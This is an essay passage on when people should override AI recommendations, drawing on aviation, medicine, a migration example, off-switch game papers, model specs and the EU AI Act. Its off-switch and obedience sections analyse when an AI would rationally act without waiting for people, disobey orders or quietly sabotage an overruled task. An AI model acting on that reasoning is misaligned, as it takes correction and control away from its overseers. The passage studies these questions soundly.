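Making the plan reversible reduces the harm a failure would do. If the company could cut that harm from 20 units to 2, the expected loss from going ahead would be 0.29, the same as after a rehearsal that catches 90% of the flaws. Reversibility also protects against flaws that no one knows how to test for, but someone has to notice the failure before customers have added many new records. The engineer should therefore set a time after which the company will no longer reverse the migration, and practise the reversal beforehand.

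Medicine allows similar compromises. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, and the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. The disagreement might lead the doctor to consider a short course of the drug, which neither had proposed. A compromise is not necessarily safer than both alternatives. For example, migrating half the customers at once, without pausing to check for problems, would still expose that entire half to the flaw.

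### Asking another person or another model

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a fixed procedure for doctors called the rule of disagreement. The doctor makes a diagnosis, and an AI then gives its own. If the two diagnoses agree, the doctor proceeds. If they disagree, a second doctor has to give an opinion.

Kempt and Nagel argue that two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other, but a doctor cannot question or change a diagnostic AI's verdict. The doctor must then either adopt a diagnosis they cannot justify or reject one without being able to say what is wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel compare the AI to a trusted colleague who gives a different diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They think the doctor should not simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague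 can no longer take responsibility for it. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they also warn that a doctor who sees the AI's answer first could work backwards to a matching diagnosis.

Part of this argument is out of date. Current language models respond to reasons, sometimes too readily, so a doctor or engineer can at least question them. But the rule is still suitable when an objection comes without an explanation, and it saves work. In the running example, second engineers would read 135 plans instead of 1,000, though nobody would recheck the ten flawed plans to which the AI raised no objection.

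Pozzi and colleagues object that a second opinion takes time, and a patient with a clot in the lung may need prompt treatment. The second doctor might also recommend a third treatment, which would add to the disagreement. Even if the two doctors agree, their agreement does not show that the AI was wrong.

The numbers support that last objection. Even if the second engineer's errors are independent of the first's, another clean review leaves about a 6% chance of a flaw, which is still above the threshold. A company that let two engineers outvote the AI would therefore run a plan it should drop. The second engineer is useful here mainly because they might find the flaw, which the team could then fix.

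An independently built model might do better. If it had the same error rates as the first AI but made its errors independently, its approval would lower the chance of a flaw from 14% to 3.6%, which is low enough to go ahead. Its review would be worth up to 0.19 units and may take only minutes. The company can check how independent the two models are by giving both old plans with known flaws and counting how often they miss the same flaws.

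The engineer could also escalate the decision to someone with more authority, who may be able to change the choices. A director might know that the supplier would extend its contract for a month, which would make postponing cheap. A director should also decide when the real dispute is about how much risk the company ought to accept. But a director who has only the engineer's summary has less evidence about the plan than the engineer does, so it helps to send the AI's objection in its original words, along with the cost of each option, a deadline, and what will happen if no reply comes. Without the last two, the matter could be settled by accident because nobody read the message in time.

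### The Überlingen collision

Some decisions leave no time for delay, testing or escalation. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. The following account comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

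A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the danger late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, the two onboard systems issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, a pilot pointed out that the system said "climb", and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his order, and the Tupolev kept descending. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

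Either source of advice could have worked on its own. The controller had given the Boeing no order, so the plane would have stayed level if its crew had ignored the onboard system.

| | Tupolev climbs, following its system | Tupolev descends, following the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing descends, following its system | They separate | They collide |
| Boeing stays level | They separate | They separate |

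The BFU confirms that the controller's order would still have prevented the collision if the onboard systems had not reacted. The crews most needed a shared rule.

The Tupolev's pilots had no clear rule for what to do when the controller and the onboard system gave conflicting instructions. Their operations manual described the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and the onboard system as an addition. According to the German broadcaster DW, Russian officials said that their pilots were expected to consider both sources before deciding. Yet ICAO (2002), the United Nations' civil aviation agency, pointed to training objectives from 1997 under which pilots who receive conflicting instructions should follow the onboard system. Other ICAO documents left pilots free to use their best judgement, and the BFU concluded that the regulations were incomplete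 and partly contradictory.

*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier near miss in nearly identical circumstances, between two aircraft carrying 677 people over Japan in January 2001.

The rule adopted afterwards gives the machine priority over the controller. ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations* require pilots to follow the onboard instruction immediately, even if a controller has ordered something else, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The British version, the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also forbids controllers to change an aircraft's path from the time its pilot reports such an instruction until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

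There were good reasons to follow the onboard systems rather than the controller. The systems coordinate with each other, while a controller does not know what they have advised unless a pilot reports it. They also intervene only when ordinary separation has failed, which may mean the controller has made a mistake. The pilots could add little of their own, since it was dark and the controller had told the Tupolev's crew to look for the other aircraft on the wrong side. The BFU accepts that pilots should have the final decision, but argues that in this situation they have no better basis for it than the system's advice.

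Aviation authorities have ruled in advance that, for one narrow kind of decision, pilots must obey the system even when its advice seems wrong. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, updated its guidance to cover cases where the system can give an instruction that looks illogical or unnecessary.

The rule has a few exceptions. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence, and pilots need not follow an instruction that would endanger the aircraft. ICAO's text also keeps a general clause about the pilot's best judgement, although the BFU thought such wording had given pilots too much freedom. A general exception like this is harder to apply in 30 seconds than a specific one.

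### When a fixed rule should favour the machine

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he said in later interviews that he had been only about 50% sure. He explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radar had not confirmed a launch. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

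At Überlingen, following a false alarm would have changed the plane's altitude by a few hundred feet. If the Soviet leadership had acted on Petrov's alarm, it could have started a nuclear war. A 50% chance that the alarm is right is therefore more than enough reason to climb, but nowhere near enough to launch missiles. The Soviet leadership could also have corrected Petrov's decision if he had been wrong, since real missiles would have appeared on radar within minutes.

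Petrov also had evidence that did not come from the satellites. The absence of radar contacts and the strangely small number of missiles were much more likely if the alarm was false. Nobody else's safety depended on his reacting predictably, whereas each crew over Überlingen needed to know what the other would do.

His case is famous because he was right, and he was nearly as ready to believe that he was wrong, so it does not show that people are generally good at rejecting false alarms. Pozzi and colleagues describe an override that ended badly: in 2015, five people were seriously injured on the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England after a person overruled its computerised safety system. Keeping a ride stopped causes only a delay, so a rule against restarting it before someone has checked the track would do little harm even if most stops were false alarms.

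A fixed rule should favour following the machine's recommendation when acting on a false alarm would do little harm, when overseers have no time to find better evidence, or when others must be able to predict what the overseers will do. The case for such a rule is weaker when the recommended action is irreversible or when evidence from a separate source will arrive in time.

The company could apply this to the hours of the migration. If a monitoring system reports missing records before customers start using the new platform, the company could require the engineer to reverse the migration at once, because reversing is still easy and arguing would use up the time left to do it. But no monitoring system should be able to trigger the deletion of the old database. Before Friday, the team can also write down specific exceptions to the rule, such as when a monitor is reading last month's data.

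People may not follow a written rule, or events may move too quickly for them to apply it. Learmount, an aviation journalist, describes a near miss in which a controller told a Boeing 767 to climb immediately, just before its onboard system told the crew to descend. The 767 passed another aircraft 400 feet apart vertically. Eurocontrol responded by repeating its rules, including that pilots must follow the system promptly and that controllers must not interfere.

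### How frequent alarms make people stop listening

Pilots can obey every instruction to climb or descend because they rarely get one. Doctors who prescribe drugs electronically may see many warnings a day about allergies, doses and interactions, and they dismiss a large share.

Some of those overrides are right. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) examined 157,483 warnings, of which doctors overrode 53%. Reviewers judged a sample of the overrides and found 53% of them appropriate. Doctors overrode warnings about allergies and kidney function at nearly the same rate (about 77% and 78%), but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of the kidney ones.

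In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong and colleagues (2018) found a higher share of appropriate overrides, 82% of 2,448. But actual or potential harm followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. The inappropriate overrides, fewer than a fifth of the total, therefore accounted for more than half of this harm. They may have involved sicker patients, so they did not necessarily cause all of the difference.

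An invented example shows how sensible people get into this position. Suppose a doctor receives 300 warnings a week. Reading one properly takes 2 minutes, and ignoring one that matters does as much harm as losing 200 minutes. Ten of the warnings are serious, and each has a 20% chance of mattering. The other 290 are routine, and each has a 0.2% chance.

| What the doctor does | Time spent reading | Expected cost of missed warnings | Total |
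|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 600 minutes | 0 | 600 minutes |
| Ignores everything | 0 | 516 minutes | 516 minutes |
| Reads only the serious ones | 20 minutes | 116 minutes | 136 minutes |

If all the warnings look alike, the doctor is better off ignoring them all, since that is a reasonable response to the average warning. But a doctor with this habit also ignores the 10 serious warnings, which account for more than three-quarters of the expected harm.

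The migration AI's false alarms are a milder version of the problem. Its objections are still worth following, but an engineer who has cancelled a dozen sound plans because of them may doubt that.

### Making alarms rarer and more useful

The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold at which the AI objects. Suppose a higher threshold makes it catch 60% of flawed plans instead of 80%, and object to 2% of sound plans instead of 10%. It would then raise 49 objections per 1,000 plans instead of 135, and 61% of them would be right instead of 30%. But if the engineers followed every objection, the company would lose more, 419 units instead of 295, because ten more flawed plans would go ahead.

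That comparison changes if the original AI's false alarms make engineers careless. If they follow every objection from the stricter AI but override more than about 18% of the original's at random, the stricter one becomes cheaper. A company therefore needs to know how its engineers respond to objections before choosing the setting.

The designers of the aircraft system faced a similar trade-off. The system can reverse its own instructions during an encounter, but only under strict conditions, which the BFU says are meant to prevent frequent reversals and so keep the system trustworthy. For example, the aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. Over Überlingen, both aircraft were descending and never met the conditions, so the Boeing's system issued an instruction to descend faster.

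Ranking alarms by severity avoids some of this loss, since the less serious ones can stay available without requiring a response. The aircraft system has two levels, and only the second is an instruction. The first, a traffic advisory, alerts pilots to look out and prepare, and ICAO forbids them to manoeuvre on that basis alone. A migration AI could likewise list minor concerns in a report and reserve "do not proceed" for flaws that could stop the service or lose data. The ranking has to be accurate, because people will read the lower levels less carefully.

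An AI could also give advice only when it is likely to help the particular person. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online workers, who estimated the risk that defendants would break the terms of their release before trial. After the workers gave their estimates, an algorithm could show them its own, except in one group that got no advice. In another group, a second program decided when to show the algorithm's estimate. It had learned from earlier participants when the algorithm tended to be more accurate than the person, and it showed the estimate in 37% of cases.

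| | No advice | Advice every time | Advice at random times | Advice when likely to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (maximum 1) | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.755 | 0.781 |
| Advice that people accepted | – | 31% | 68% | 74% |
| Violators rated low-risk | 36% | 42% | 44% | 51% |
| Other defendants rated high-risk | 53% | 38% | 39% | 23% |

People accepted rare advice more than twice as often as constant advice, even when the rare advice came at random. But rarity alone did not make them more accurate, since the random group scored lower than the group that always got advice. Well-timed advice improved accuracy slightly over constant advice, but people who received it still scored slightly below the algorithm alone, at 0.801.

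The bottom two rows are more worrying because, with selective advice, people missed more of the defendants who went on to break the terms, though they raised far fewer false alarms. If about 30% of defendants break the terms, as in the data behind the algorithm, selective advice is better than constant advice only when a miss is less than about four times as bad as a false alarm. In the migration, a miss is 20 times as bad, so with the same pattern of errors selective advice would be worse than constant advice. A company could train the second program to weigh misses more heavily, but Noti and Chen's program learned only which estimate was closer.

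Selective advice also makes silence harder to interpret. When an AI objects to every flaw it finds, its silence is good evidence that a plan is sound. If it speaks only when it expects to improve the engineer's decision, its silence could also mean that it expects the engineer to notice the flaw or that it is unsure. In Zurich, the visual alarm on the controller's radar screens would have warned him two and a half minutes before the collision, but it was unavailable during maintenance and nobody had told him. An AI reviewer should at least report which version of the plan it read and whether it has anything to add, so that an engineer does not mistake a review that never ran for one that found nothing.

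## Who keeps the power to override and who answers for its use

The engineer in the example has the power to override the AI. Whether the company should give anyone that power is a separate question from whether the engineer should use it this Friday. A company could let its engineers override the AI but expect them to defer to nearly all of its objections. It could also withhold the power for certain decisions, as aviation authorities did for pilots instructed to climb or descend.

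### Reasons to keep a power that people often misuse

The main argument against giving people the power to override is their record of using it. Most judges in the bail study made worse decisions than the algorithm, and the moderately skilled engineers in the earlier example left their company 60 units worse off per 1,000 plans. A company that cared only about average accuracy might well take the power away.

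But an objection can contain a value judgment as well as an estimate. A more accurate AI is better at predicting how long an outage will last, but its accuracy does not settle whether leaving the old supplier is worth the outage. This argument applies only to the value judgment. The company could decide how bad a failure would be compared with a lost weekend, then let the AI estimate the risk.

The people affected by a decision also need someone to hold accountable. A customer who loses a week of records can demand an explanation from a manager, and a court can order the company to pay. An AI can write an explanation, but it cannot pay compensation or lose its job. Making a person answerable achieves little, though, if that person could not realistically have decided otherwise.

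A third reason is that the AI may break. Suppose it starts objecting to every plan. If the company has to follow it, the company drops all 950 sound plans in every 1,000 and loses 950 units. If engineers can override it, and their own reviews catch 60% of flaws without rejecting any sound plans, they run 20 flawed plans and lose 400 units. The power to override then reduces losses by 550 units per 1,000 plans. It increases them by 60 while the AI is working normally, so it reduces losses overall only if the AI is broken for at least about 10% of all plans.

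The company can do better by letting only a director suspend the AI, and only on evidence of a fault. It then keeps much of the protection and avoids most of the poor overrides. Someone still has to notice the fault. A sudden flood of objections is obvious, but few doctors in the heart-sound trial noticed that their AI was getting worse.

Finally, the company may not know what the AI's training has led it to pursue. Letting people overrule an AI with good aims makes decisions somewhat less accurate, but a company that must follow the advice of an AI with bad aims has no remedy. A company that has allowed too many overrides can also tighten its rules later. Requiring people to follow the AI may be harder to reverse, because the engineers who could have managed without it may have left by the time the company discovers the mistake.

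### The off-switch game

An AI that can act on its own might prevent people from overruling it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to let people overrule it. In the paper's model, a machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow or reject it. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is.

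Suppose an AI could start the migration itself. A good migration gains the company 10 units, a bad one loses it 10, and switching off gains nothing. The table shows the average result of acting at once and of waiting for the engineer.

| AI's confidence that the migration is good | Acts at once | Waits for an engineer who is never wrong | Waits for an engineer who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
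| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If the engineer is never wrong, it is always better for the AI to wait for the engineer's decision, because the engineer stops only bad migrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a machine serving a perfectly rational person never gains by disabling its off switch, and that it gains by leaving the switch alone whenever it is unsure whether its action is good.

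The result weakens once the person makes mistakes. With an engineer who is wrong 10% of the time, the AI should wait only if its own chance of being wrong is above 10%. In this model, an AI that knows it is more accurate than its overseer has no reason to wait. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

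They also studied a more realistic person, who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's true value, and P(C) is the chance that the person reverses what the machine would have done alone. The gain grows with the machine's uncertainty and the quality of the person's judgment, and shrinks as the machine's estimate of the action's value moves further from zero.

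*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a trade-off in how certain a machine should be. If it is too certain, it has little reason to defer to a person it knows to be irrational, but if it is too uncertain, it asks so often that it is of little use. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the machine as unsure as possible. Overconfidence is still the more dangerous failure, because an overconfident machine would be hardest to correct when it was wrong.

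### When the machine misunderstands what people want

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that tries to work out a person's preferences from the series of orders they give it. A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person giving the orders. If that person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a correct model of their preferences does better by occasionally disobeying.

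That advantage depends on the model being correct. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. Adding irrelevant features to the model was much less harmful, because the robot became more obedient and still eventually learned the right preferences.

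The migration AI could easily have this problem. If its model of the company includes uptime and cost but not the wish to leave the old supplier, an engineer who accepts a four-hour outage will look careless. The more consistently the engineer acts on that wish, the more of the engineer's decisions the AI will misclassify as mistakes.

Milli and colleagues also tested a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This check improved the performance of robots whose models lacked features, and robots with complete models lost nothing in the long run. The researchers conclude that machines should eventually learn when to disobey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

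### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

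| | Code suits version 1.0 | Code suits version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always asks permission but cannot describe the code, the user should approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs the older code without asking and requests permission only for the newer code, which could crash the computer, the average rises to 1.75. So even a perfectly rational user can be better off with an AI that sometimes acts without asking.

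If the AI could tell the user which code it had, the user could decide every case correctly, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues show that, in general, if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. But partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, sometimes make it best for the AI to defer less often.

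*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a related failure. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors detect a partly collapsed bracket that the operator cannot see. A safe retrieval gains 430 units and a hazardous one loses 840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the retrieval looks worth 49 units on average, and she would approve it.

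The robot can ask her to review the plan, which lowers the result by 100 units. If she treats the request as routine, she will approve the plan anyway and the stack will fall. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she will know from the request that she should stop the retrieval. This shared understanding improves the average result by 96 units, even if half of all operators would let the retrieval go ahead regardless.

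The operator could override in both versions, but this helped only when they treated the request as evidence. An engineer who rereads the plan, finds nothing wrong and gives the AI's objection no weight makes the same mistake as an operator who disregards the request. Tong recommends making requests credible, or rare enough to be informative. This is also a reason to reduce false alarms.

All four models are based on the assumption that the machine is trying to serve the person. They show when such a machine would accept being overruled, but a company cannot use them to tell whether its own AI has that aim.

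### What developers tell their models to do

AI developers therefore also give models rules, rather than relying on them to work out for themselves that they should defer. OpenAI publishes its rules in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), the new version adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

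The Spec also ranks the people a model answers to. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. In the migration, the company that set up the AI could decide which of its engineers may overrule an objection.

Anthropic publishes a similar document, which it calls a constitution, for its Claude models. The January 2026 version allows Claude to disagree openly, even with Anthropic, and to refuse to take part in anything it considers seriously wrong, as a conscientious objector would. It does not allow Claude to resist through deception or sabotage, or by trying to avoid shutdown or retraining. Anthropic accepts that Claude may sometimes be right when people overrule it, but argues that people should be able to trust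 Claude even though they do not have its evidence.

Under either set of rules, if the engineer overrides an AI's objection, the AI should state its concerns clearly and then not interfere with the migration. It should not quietly slow down a script or change a setting to prove its point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they give little guidance in harder cases.

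Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that machines should sometimes refuse requests, because a machine that does everything people ask may be unsafe. But machines are also sometimes wrong, they argue, so operators should not have to accept every refusal. A company can let an AI refuse and still keep the final decision with people. For example, if the AI will not run a migration script, an engineer can run it by hand.

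None of these documents guarantees how a model will behave. The company can test its own AI by overriding it during a rehearsal and checking the logs to see what it did afterwards.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and law enforcement, but probably not an AI that reviews an ordinary company's database migrations. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and disregard, override or reverse them. They must also be able to stop the system.

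When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, at least two people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

As passed in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, says most global companies must comply by December 2027 and complains that nobody has explained exactly how.

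The Act gives overseers the means to override but does not specify when they should. A company could meet all these requirements and still have overseers who make its decisions worse.

### Green's case against relying on overseers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies and proposals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 required "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies call for, and that the policies do harm by making flawed systems seem safe enough to use.

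Green gives the example of a 2016 ruling in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program's risk scores when sentencing, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The court may not have trusted the program alone, but it had little evidence that adding a judge would fix the problem.

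An experiment by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, reported in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, supports part of this argument. In it, 292 students at ETH, a Swiss university, predicted other people's results in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from a person, which the researchers had matched to be almost identical. When students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the model, and that share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust it.

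The students' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, although for the model's estimates the loss was small enough to be due to chance. Students were less likely to adjust an estimate when its error was large, which is when a human check would have been most valuable, and the adjustments they did make to such estimates tended to be smaller.

The students saw only short profiles of strangers, so they had little private information to add. The higher uptake neither helped nor hurt, because both sources were equally accurate. If an algorithm is much better than the alternative, letting people adjust it could still improve decisions overall by persuading more of them to use it.

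Green proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight." Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A private company could copy the first step by testing whether its engineers and the AI make better decisions together than either does alone.

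One possible reply is that an approval process cannot catch a fault that appears later, such as the wrong risk scores in Allegheny County, some of which child-welfare workers caught. Green cites the study of those workers but gives more weight to research in which people did worse. Another possible reply is that a tool that is unsafe alone may still be useful to someone who knows what it lacks. For example, the migration AI can't see the engineer's backup, but that is not a good reason to stop using it.

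The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) accepts many of the same criticisms but proposes ways to improve oversight, such as allowing more time for reviews and auditing decisions. Green would also allow human oversight where evidence supports it, so the two positions differ mainly on whether an organisation must show that its oversight works before it can use the system. For decisions such as prison sentences, where mistakes are serious and hard to undo, Green's stricter rule seems better.

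### How blame changes what overseers do

In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said that facial recognition had not failed. Green replies that the chief and the companies had chosen to use a system that, by the chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked more carefully, but they had no say in that choice.

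Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as Elish is quoted in the European Union's paper.

The prospect of blame can also affect decisions. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked American adults to act as jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI had flagged the problem than if the AI had missed it too. Hearing about the AI's error rates made them more lenient.

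Real juries would see a similarly one-sided sample. A radiologist who rejects a false alarm spares a patient unnecessary tests, and nobody sues. In most cases that reach court, the AI was right, so a radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow even an AI that is often wrong.

The migration example shows how this can cost a company money. In the earlier case, a failure is 4 times as bad for the company as a dropped plan, so the engineer should override when the chance of a flaw is below 20%. After a clean review, that chance is 14%, and the engineer should override. But suppose the engineer expects to be blamed for a failed override as if it were 20 times as bad as a dropped plan. The engineer's personal threshold is then 4.8%, and following the objection is safer for his or her career. If the engineer follows it, the company loses 0.86 units on average instead of 0.58.

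Pressure can also make engineers override too often if managers complain about every postponement and a failure would be blamed on the whole team.

A company can reduce both distortions by judging a decision by what the engineer knew at the time. An engineer who recorded a 14% risk, gave reasons and followed the company's threshold made a reasonable decision even if the migration failed. Managers should answer for what they control, such as the choice of AI, the threshold and the deadline. The AI's developer should answer for faults it knew about and did not disclose.

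Few organisations have settled in advance who can override an AI and who answers for it. For *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, Drogt, Jongsma and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 Dutch heart doctors and 20 patients in 2020 and 2021 about an AI designed to rule out heart disease. Participants expected the AI to shift responsibility and trust between the people involved, and the researchers list shared responsibility and overruling the AI among the unresolved questions.

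### Time, authority, information and skill

An overseer who must answer for an override needs enough time to review the objection. The EU's data protection supervisor lists providing that time among the organisation's duties, not the individual's. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who supervise AI agents click through so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they are approving. An engineer who has to clear 40 objections by Friday evening has the power to override but too little time to use it well.

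The engineer also needs the authority to act without first persuading a manager whose bonus depends on the migration date. The engineer needs information too, including the code and logs, the AI's recent accuracy, and how serious the company considers each mistake.

Skill is the hardest of these to keep. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this irony of automation to AI agents. Green adds that organisations often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to check its work. Checking can be easier than doing the work when the AI supplies a test or a proof, but many systems supply neither.

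Some of the clearest evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients could explain some of the drop.

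Evidence from office work is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite software developers who feel distant from the code they are supposed to review, and experienced developers who rely too heavily on AI in unfamiliar programming languages. They also warn that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skills to check the AI's work.

Even a moderate loss of skill could change what the engineer should do. If review sensitivity falls from 60% to 40%, the chance of a flaw after a clean review rises from 14% to just over 20%. When a failure is 4 times as bad as a dropped plan, the engineer should then follow the objection instead of overriding it. The engineer would probably not notice the loss, since missing more flaws feels the same as having fewer to find.

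The company can slow this loss by having engineers regularly review some plans without the AI, and by rotating the job so that several people stay in practice. It should also repeat the planted-flaw test every year. If the engineers' score has fallen, the company should stop using the old figure to decide who may override the AI and on what evidence.
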